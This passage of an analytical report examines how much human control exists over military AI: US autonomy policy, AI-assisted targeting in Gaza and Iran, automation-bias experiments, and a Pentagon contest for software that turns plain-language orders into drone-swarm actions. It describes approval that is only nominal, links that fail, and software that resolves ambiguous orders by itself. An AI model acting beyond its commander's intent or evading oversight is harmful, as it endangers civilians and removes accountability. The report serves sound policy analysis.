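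Tan also asks how the directive would apply to "agentic warfare", a term from the company Scale AI for agents that analyse incoming information, propose courses of action to commanders and carry out multi-step plans. He thinks autonomy may in future lie less in any one weapon than in a network connecting many of them. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it might not apply to a planning agent even though it applies to every drone the agent directs.

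*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, proposes a way to close this gap. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it. It would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or runs as command software. This definition would bring a fully automatic campaign planner under the directive. It would not cover a planner if an officer approves every strike, even if she understands little of the plan, because her approval counts as further intervention.

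CSIS judged in July 2026 that nobody had fielded a drone that could take a goal and handle everything from the route to the strike, though it thought Russia's V2U had come closest. Tan interprets US policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis.

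### Flexibility and its critics

The argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined is that the right amount of human involvement depends on the context, a view Britain shares. Tan cites a 2016 statement at the UN in which the United States called the vagueness deliberate for this reason. Horowitz adds that American forces expect to lose reliable communications in a war in the Indo-Pacific, and that a weapon that needs permission for every shot would then be useless.

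He says most of the directive's requirements already apply to every weapon. When the 2023 revision appeared, he told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found that the additions were mostly clarifications, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review, with no major new limits.

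Critics thought this was the problem. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, objected that it could help the development of autonomous weapons instead of controlling it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers, and called for both a national law and a treaty. A stronger version of the complaint is that an undefined standard binds nobody, because the officials who apply the word "appropriate" also decide what it means.

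Some of the directive's requirements are fairly concrete. A weapon would fail them if it kept attacking after leaving its assigned area, or if its operators had no clear way to switch it off. Vague wording can also restrain people more than intended. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department read the original review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems at all.

The complaint is right about the central phrase. The text does not specify whether a commander who sends out the fourth machine at midnight must reconsider at four o'clock, or how much she must know about the plan it has made. Two sets of officials could give opposite answers and both comply. The standard is also internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Outsiders can find out some of what the department does, because recent defence laws require the secretary to notify Congress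 of changes to the directive and of waivers, and to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which is meant to speed up the use of AI in defence and intelligence. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

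The memorandum neither uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" nor orders the department to drop it. It requires AI to be steerable and controllable. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what a commander needs from a machine that acts on intent. Controllability means being able to monitor what the system does and correct it "as needed". This demands less than approving each attack, because people could correct the system after the first strikes had gone wrong. The White House also holds commanders accountable, but mentions this in connection with civil liberties, not individual attacks.

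The department missed the deadline, at least publicly. Tan Jingjing (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying a Washington Post report, that the revision was under way but that the government had published no new version by late September. None appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force and the changes are unknown. According to the same report, several of its provisions resemble safeguards that American diplomats had just helped to remove from a UN text. The department may want to change those provisions, but diplomats can oppose an international commitment to a rule that their own forces will keep.

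The Pentagon is reorganising to field many more of these weapons. On 30 September Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for nominating a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it does not.

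### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put more content into the standard. Its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027, which it completed on 10 June 2026, keeps the requirement of appropriate human judgement and would write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the systems would also need:

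- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it;
- a way to intervene in or terminate an operation;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate clause bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to hold autonomous weapons back. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft.

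The rule on termination could matter most. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can overrule after launch, satisfies the directive as he interprets it. If the law required people to be able to stop every autonomous weapon, that missile and the Harpy would be illegal. If a time limit or an automatic abort were enough, both might be legal after some changes. The final wording would have to specify which is required. This is difficult because a right to intervene is of little use when the command cannot get through, as with the jammed radio at the river.

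Records of targeting logic would help investigators most with simple weapons. The second machine could store the image it captured and the target-list entry it matched. The fourth machine could store its plan and its stated reasons, but a language model's explanation of a decision is not always a reliable account of what produced it. The incident repository would still be useful. If the fourth machine overlooked an unstated limit at one crossing, other commanders could learn of it from the repository before the same thing happened at theirs, and a commander who ignored that warning would find it harder to call the next case unforeseeable.

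Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's operational testing office, because the committee wants that office to verify that the weapons work against adaptive enemies. The department's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The provisions become law only if both chambers of Congress agree on a single text and the president signs it. As of early December 2026, there was no confirmation that this had happened.

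## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: what human approval amounts to

Decision-support systems, which propose targets for a person to approve, fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon. Israel has used them in Gaza and the United States in Iran. How much control human approval provided depends on what the approvers knew and how long they had to decide.

### Lavender in Gaza

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported anonymous testimony from six intelligence officers that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) summarised the investigation but could not verify its sources. By its account, Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. The system flagged up to 37,000 people and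 was reportedly right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 3,700 of the 37,000.

In testimony reprinted by Longreads (2024), an officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind the Lavender software's choice, so their check would catch a woman flagged by mistake but not a man who had nothing to do with Hamas. Another officer, whose testimony the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, handled dozens of targets a day and felt they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sources in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said that before October 2023 several people would discuss each target and a legal adviser would sign it off,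 but that after the Hamas attack superiors constantly pressed them for more targets.

The Israeli military (IDF) denied most of this. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. A military spokesman quoted by Space War added that every target needs approval from both an intelligence officer and a field commander. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

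The two accounts may partly describe different stages. Spending only twenty seconds at one stage would matter less if somebody else had examined the evidence properly, but the officers' testimony suggests that often nobody had. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without access to the army's systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges this limit but judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

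### Maven in the Iran campaign

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack in the same program. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary language and help them develop courses of action. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, has filled that role.

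Officials have confirmed only part of how AI was used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that they had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI tools could cut some work from days to seconds. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said in a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He did not name any system or say how long those decisions took. His statement would be true even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on each target, so it does not show how careful the review was.

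O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. CSIS describes the first day's figure as ten times what was possible before Maven. But software can help with a strike without proposing the target, for example by sorting images or choosing an aircraft, and the share of targets that Maven proposed is not public.

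The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examines Maven's early use in Somalia from December 2017 and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, but the number of strikes that used it is classified, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software.

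Maven, as described, does not act on a commander's intent. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes will bring victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of listed targets, but the war was still going on in late November.

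### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while some early counts were as high as 175. An American official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

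Unnamed sources have given different explanations. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. CNN's sources, in a report republished by Egypt Independent, said the military had relied on outdated intelligence and believed the site was a Revolutionary Guards naval base. An analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went unnoticed, partly because the military's systems did not share data. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) says that in September Bloomberg also blamed old satellite images and reported that the military had used Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

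These explanations are compatible. People could have failed to update a record, software could have turned that record into a proposal, and an officer could have approved it without seeing a recent picture. If so, a person made the final decision but knew less about the target than an analyst had known years earlier.

### The time a review takes

The IDF's own list of duties gives an idea of what an officer must do to approve an attack properly. Suppose the software flags a man in a block of flats. The officer has to:

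- examine the evidence that he belongs to an armed group;
- confirm that he is in the building now;
- estimate how many civilians are there or next door;
- consider whether a different weapon or time would harm fewer of them;
- weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of killing him.

Five minutes for each task would be quick, and comes to 25 minutes. Someone with 20 seconds has four seconds for each.

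The table shows how many reviewers an army would need for 1,000 proposals a day, roughly the number of targets struck on the first day in Iran. It assumes 12-hour shifts without a break and one reviewer per proposal.

| Time per proposal | Total review time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 |
| 25 minutes | 417 hours | 35 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

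In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. If all 20 did nothing but review, they would have 14 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals. A commander who had to approve every proposal would have 43 seconds for each. At about 430 targets a day, the average rate in the war's first month, the reviewers would have 33 minutes per target and the commander would have 100 seconds.

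These are not estimates of what happened in Iran. Planners probably reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war. Early review gives them more time per target, but a building's use can change between the review and the strike.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, a reviewer may defer to the software. This tendency, called automation bias, is hard to diagnose from accidents. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes this mainly to automation bias, writing that the ship's computer labelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the opposite error, writing that the computer identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overruled it.

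Experiments can separate the two errors because the researchers know the right answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

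Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an algorithm, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Skill mattered about as much. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every practice round right. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice, not automation bias.

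Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

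The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This comparison is doubtful because the study appears to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the algorithm confirmed it would then count as having rejected its advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, there should have been about 519 trials with AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the cadet, and the study counts 516.

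The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the description did not predict accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Officers may likewise defer more to targeting software when their army tells them it has passed its tests, even if those tests did not resemble the war they are fighting.

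The experiments are limited evidence about combat. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven may see the yellow box first. The task had a single correct answer, unlike a judgement about whether civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody died, no superior demanded more targets, and the session ended after ten rounds. The experiments did not test whether people miss targets or dangers that the software does not flag. The cadets' advantage may come from training, from selection, or partly from the three years between the two surveys.

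The machine's accuracy is another difference. Random advice is wrong half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when software was consistently very accurate. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and its reviewers catch 50, while a more accurate one makes 20 errors and its reviewers catch two. With the more accurate system, 18 errors get through instead of 50, so it is safer overall even though its reviewers catch only a tenth of the errors.

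### Approvals and limits set in advance

An officer who has 43 seconds for each proposal, and sees only the evidence that the software presents, may control very little. Another officer might send the second machine in the river example, which attacks vehicles on a target list, to the far bank. She studies the bank at midnight, finds no civilians there, and allows attacks only on bridge-laying tanks until one o'clock. Although she approves no individual strike, she has a better idea of what the machine will hit than the first officer has of the targets he approves. A rule requiring human approval of every strike would still ban her weapon while allowing the software he uses.

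If commanders lower the score at which the targeting system Lavender flags someone, they may add thousands of people to its list before any reviewer sees a name. Whoever sets that score, or the number of civilians a strike is allowed to kill, can affect more deaths than any officer who approves individual strikes.

Limits set in advance could also have helped in Minab. If Maven had rejected every target without a satellite image from the past month, someone would have had to look at the site again. A hurried officer can forget to check an image's age, but the software would apply the limit to every proposed target. Such limits prevent only mistakes that somebody foresaw. Loose limits are worse than a hurried review, because then nobody checks the targets.

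As Article 36 argues, a legal rule that requires only that a person approve the attack would therefore miss much of what matters. States removed a provision on target review from the UN draft in 2026.

### Whether the software can improve precautions

Defenders of targeting software argue that it can help armies take the precautions the law requires. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special forces harmed fewer civilians, more of their missions succeeded. Software could compare new satellite images with old ones to detect that a naval building had become a school, and it could show an analyst's forgotten note to the officer who needs it.

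The software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, which produced the software, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 22 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time, analysts would have more than six hours. Commanders could use those hours to examine the same targets more carefully, or to approve about 17 times as many with no more care than before.

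CSIS claims that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives figures only for speed. Maven correctly recognised objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has improved a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in Iran, but even software that recognised every building correctly would not show who was inside.

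Institutions choose whether commanders use the extra time for precautions. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Crootof writes that the Pentagon scrapped the policy and eliminated the posts under Hegseth. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike, because an army that doesn't check cannot tell whether its software is making things better or worse.

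Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. A second program with access to newer information could flag an outdated record that a tired reviewer would miss. But if both programs rely on the same old database, their results will match, and the reviewer will have even less reason to doubt them.

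## The Pentagon's Orchestrator contest: plain-language orders to groups of drones

Maven proposes targets and an officer decides on them. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest for software that instead starts with an officer's order. The officer says or writes what she wants done, and the software works out what each drone in a group should do. If this works for broad orders, the software will resemble the fourth machine in the river example, which makes its own plan from a commander's order.

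### The $100 million prize

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings technology start-ups into American defence work, runs the contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. On 13 January, DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wanted people to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Such orders are close to a commander's intent and leave the method to the machine.

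The Pentagon has more trouble using drones in large numbers than buying them. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Ukrainian units assign an operator to each drone, and that American commanders cannot spare the troops to do the same. Earlier US Navy trials involved either about a dozen autonomous boats making very simple manoeuvres or aircraft flying a choreographed routine. The Orchestrator has to direct air, land and sea drones from different makers, and the drones may have to change their plans on the way.

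Companies had 12 days to apply. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* reports that those selected had to be ready for testing within 10 days, with harder stages following over six months. Companies that fail a stage leave the contest, and those that perform well can move directly to further contracts. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* describes five phases, the first involving only software and later ones using real vehicles. The drones must eventually share information about targets, and the last requirement is "launch to termination", which could refer to the end of the flight or of the target. A defence official said when the contest launched that the software would directly affect the drones' lethality.

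SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered together and were expected to work on the whole project. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and has argued for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* also lists Palantir and OpenAI among the companies that passed the first round. Anthropic submitted a proposal too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

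Google was selected but withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources, according to Tom's Hardware. It still signed a separate classified AI agreement with the Pentagon in April, which more than 600 employees had urged it to reject.

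The contest's original six months would have ended in the summer, but it was still running in late autumn. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results once the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders cannot tell how often the software follows an order correctly or how broad an order it can handle.

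### From an order to a report

The entrants have not published their designs, but any such software must perform roughly six steps. One language model might do several of them at once.

Transcription turns speech into text. Troops talk faster than they type, and speaking leaves their hands free for a weapon and their eyes free to watch their surroundings, but battlefield noise makes speech harder to transcribe. In January Breaking Defense wrote that voice control was probably the project's biggest challenge. If the software writes "fifty metres" for "fifteen metres", every later step will use the wrong number.

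The next step extracts goals and constraints from the text and puts them in a form a planning program can use. The river order would yield a goal (no enemy crossing), an end time (dawn) and two constraints (the bridge stays up and civilians stay unharmed). Some orders need little more than this, such as the contest's example "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which names five craft and a standard diagonal formation.

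Most orders also leave gaps. Another example from the contest orders drones to hold position, save their batteries and await new orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It doesn't define a threat or specify whether the drones should report, follow or attack one that crosses the line. A trained crew would consult its standing orders, but software without an equivalent will fill these gaps on its own.

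The planner then allocates tasks to the drones. During execution, each drone follows its route, avoids obstacles and tries to recognise whatever it was sent to find. When a drone crashes or a target moves, the planner has to reallocate the tasks, perhaps without being able to get human input.

In the last step, the drones report back. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* imagines a group of undersea drones, one of which attacks a contact and falls silent. Another relays a message that the contact has been engaged and the remaining two drones are undamaged, and the watch officer orders them to assess the damage. This short message omits how the first drone identified its target, which the officer would need to know to judge whether the attack was a mistake.

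Because jamming or terrain may cut the link, the contest's guidance requires the software to show operators realistically whether they can reach the drones and what the drones are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". A map that kept showing each drone at its last known position would give an officer at the river the impression that she could still stop an attack. A useful display would show her that the link failed 14 minutes ago and that two armed drones may strike any tank on the approach road.

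### Task allocation as a minimisation problem

The planner starts with a list of drones and a list of tasks. It gives each drone-task pair a cost, cᵢⱼ, for sending drone i on task j. The cost might be minutes of flight, battery used, the risk of losing the drone, or a mixture. A variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i gets task j and 0 if it does not. The planner looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost:

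minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every drone i, so that no drone has two tasks at once;
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = nⱼ for every task j, where nⱼ is the number of drones the task needs;
- xᵢⱼ = 0 for every forbidden pair, such as an unarmed drone and a strike.

Sending the nearest drone to a task does not always minimise total flight time. Suppose drone A is three minutes from the first task and four from the second, while drone B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If A goes to the first task because it is closest, B must fly nine minutes to the second, for a total of 12 minutes. Sending A to the second and B to the first takes a total of eight.

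There are 479,001,600 ways to match twelve drones with twelve different tasks, and standard algorithms find the best one almost instantly. The problem becomes harder when tasks must happen in sequence or when one drone does several in a row, but the mathematics is still the best understood part of the process. The difficult part is deciding what the tasks are and how to score each pairing of drone and task.

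"Spare civilians" shows why. The planner could treat it as a constraint and forbid any strike near an occupied house, or it could treat the risk to civilians as a penalty to weigh against other goals. Suppose that striking a tank beside a farmhouse instead of waiting for it on the road saves 20 minutes of flying and carries a one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian. If the planner counts a civilian death as 100 minutes of flying, the expected penalty is 10 minutes, so it strikes beside the farmhouse. If it counts a death as 1,000 minutes, the expected penalty is 100 minutes, so it waits. The commander never specified this number. The comparison is also legally wrong, because the rule of proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and saved flying time is a poor measure of that advantage.

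### Two readings of the river order

Suppose the commander at the river has twelve drones: four scouts, two jammers and six armed drones, two of which can destroy a tank. Like the costs above, these figures are illustrative. Her order is the same as before. At 1 a.m. the scouts find three enemy tanks parked near a farm on the far bank, two kilometres from the bridge.

"Deny" could mean stopping anyone who tries to cross, or destroying the force that is able to cross. Each reading gives the planner a different list of tasks.

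| Task | Stop anyone who tries to cross | Destroy the force that could cross |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the tanks and the farm | 2 scouts | 3 scouts |
| Watch the road and the bridge | 2 scouts | 1 scout |
| Jam the tanks' radios | 2 jammers, if the tanks move | 2 jammers, now |
| Strike | 2 armed drones, at the lead tank on the road, if it moves | 6 armed drones, at all three tanks, now |
| Reserve | 4 armed drones | None |

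If the tanks stay where they are, the first plan kills nobody. The second destroys three tanks within minutes and may injure whoever is asleep in the farmhouse. If the tanks set off at four o'clock, the first plan hits one of them on an empty road, where the wreck blocks the other two. The first plan is also riskier for the commander, because fog might hide the tanks or the drones might run low on battery before dawn. A captain could defend either plan to a superior, and the allocation program would solve either one perfectly.

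She could clarify the order by adding "strike only if they move", but she may not realise that she needs to, and the software may not detect the ambiguity and ask. If it asked about every gap, she would end up programming the drones by conversation, which plain-language orders are meant to avoid. A reasonable rule would be for the software to ask whenever two plausible readings lead to strikes on different people, and to fill other gaps without asking. It would still need a default for when the radio is jammed. Choosing the reading with the fewest strikes would be cautious, but it might lose the crossing.

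The US directive would class the twelve drones as autonomous on either reading, but probably as semi-autonomous if the commander picked out the three tanks herself. Descriptions of a related experiment on 8 January, called Swarm Forge, blurred this distinction. A Pentagon video shows a "brain" drone and three expendable ones striking three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The narrator says the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Both statements can be true if "identify" only means finding the targets the operator had chosen, but someone who heard only the narrator would put the system in the wrong class.

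### How small errors compound

Even when an order is clear, the software has to get many steps right to carry it out. Suppose an order takes 20 steps, counting each phrase the software interprets and each object it recognises, and that each step is right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent. An army that gave 30 such orders in a night could expect at least one error in carrying out about ten of them. The table gives the chance of an error-free result for other illustrative figures.

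| Accuracy of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Real errors are not independent. However they are related, 20 steps that are each 98 per cent reliable will all succeed between 60 and 98 per cent of the time. The chance is highest when failures come together, so that most orders go perfectly and a few go wrong at nearly every step. Software could plausibly fail this way, because a misread goal corrupts every later step. This pattern may produce a higher success rate in tests but be worse at the river, where all twelve drones would act on the same mistake.

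If the software or a person caught and corrected half the errors at each step, the accuracy of each step would rise from 98 to 99 per cent and the chance of a faultless result from 67 to 82 per cent. Many errors are also harmless, such as a boat being slightly out of formation, but recording a grain lorry as a tank might get its driver killed. An overall success rate would therefore be a poor measure of the danger unless the Pentagon also published which steps failed.

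### Limiting OpenAI to translation

Two companies included OpenAI's technology in their bids. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. One bid, from Applied Intuition, calls OpenAI's part "mission control". Some defence officials told Manson that any company's generative AI should translate orders and not control how drones behave, because language models can produce false statements that look reliable.

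This limit is clear and sensible for an order like "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". It means much less for "deny the enemy this crossing", because no digital instruction corresponds to "deny". The program that translates the order has to choose between waiting for the tanks and attacking them beside the farm. If it writes "strike three tanks now", it has in effect chosen the targets, even if another company's software flies the drones and releases the weapons.

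The limit could work if the translation did not resolve ambiguities in the commander's order. OpenAI's model could pass on "deny" with both possible meanings and let the commander choose. The companies could also require her to approve the translated instructions, in plain language, before any drone moves. It is unclear from the published descriptions of the bid which program decides what an ambiguous order means.

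OpenAI may have trouble enforcing the limit. A spokesperson said that the bids used the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would ensure any use complied with its policies. But if the partners run an open model on their own computers, they can modify it, and OpenAI may have no way of seeing what they use it for. Running the model locally also has a military advantage, because the Orchestrator may eventually have to work without a cloud connection.

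### From meaningful human control to meaningful human command

This kind of software fits badly with a rule that someone must consider each attack, because it is meant to let one person direct many drones that may be out of contact. In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues proposed changing the rule by replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", under which a machine acts by itself within the bounds of a human commander's intent.

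They rely on the distinction between command and control in Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her job is to decide and lead. Control is narrower, and means authority over part of what other organisations do to carry out orders. In their view, debates about autonomous weapons have focused on control, although armies assign responsibility through command.

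They also argue, on practical grounds, that a weapon that depends on constant supervision is easier to defeat, because an enemy will try to cut or exploit any link the supervisor needs. Supervision also slows the machine down, which removes much of the reason for using a machine. A machine that has been given a commander's intent can keep working when the link fails. It could also divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, as an Orchestrator would.

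The phrase comes from S. Kate Devitt, who used it in 2023 for a different arrangement. Under her proposal, commanders would sign directives setting out in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations, much as patients sign directives about future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues rely instead on mission command, so their machine has more freedom to work out what to do in situations nobody listed.

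Their contrast between command and control depends partly on their definition of control as a supervisory relationship, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre's version requires less than that, and the Red Cross proposal relies heavily on limits that people set beforehand. Meaningful human command differs from those two versions more in how broad a purpose a person may give the weapon than in whether someone watches it.

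### The casualty evacuation

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle. A loitering munition has hit an armoured vehicle and badly wounded a soldier. Anti-aircraft weapons make evacuation by helicopter too dangerous, and carrying the soldier out would take other soldiers away from the fight. The commander tells the uncrewed vehicle aloud to take the soldier to surgery, and gives it priorities and limits.

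The vehicle proposes three routes: a fast one across open ground, a slower one under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might drain its batteries. The commander picks the second and tells it to put concealment before speed. It must report if the risk of detection rises above a set level. If leaving the route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey, it must notify her with a recommendation. The vehicle repeats the mission to her before it sets off.

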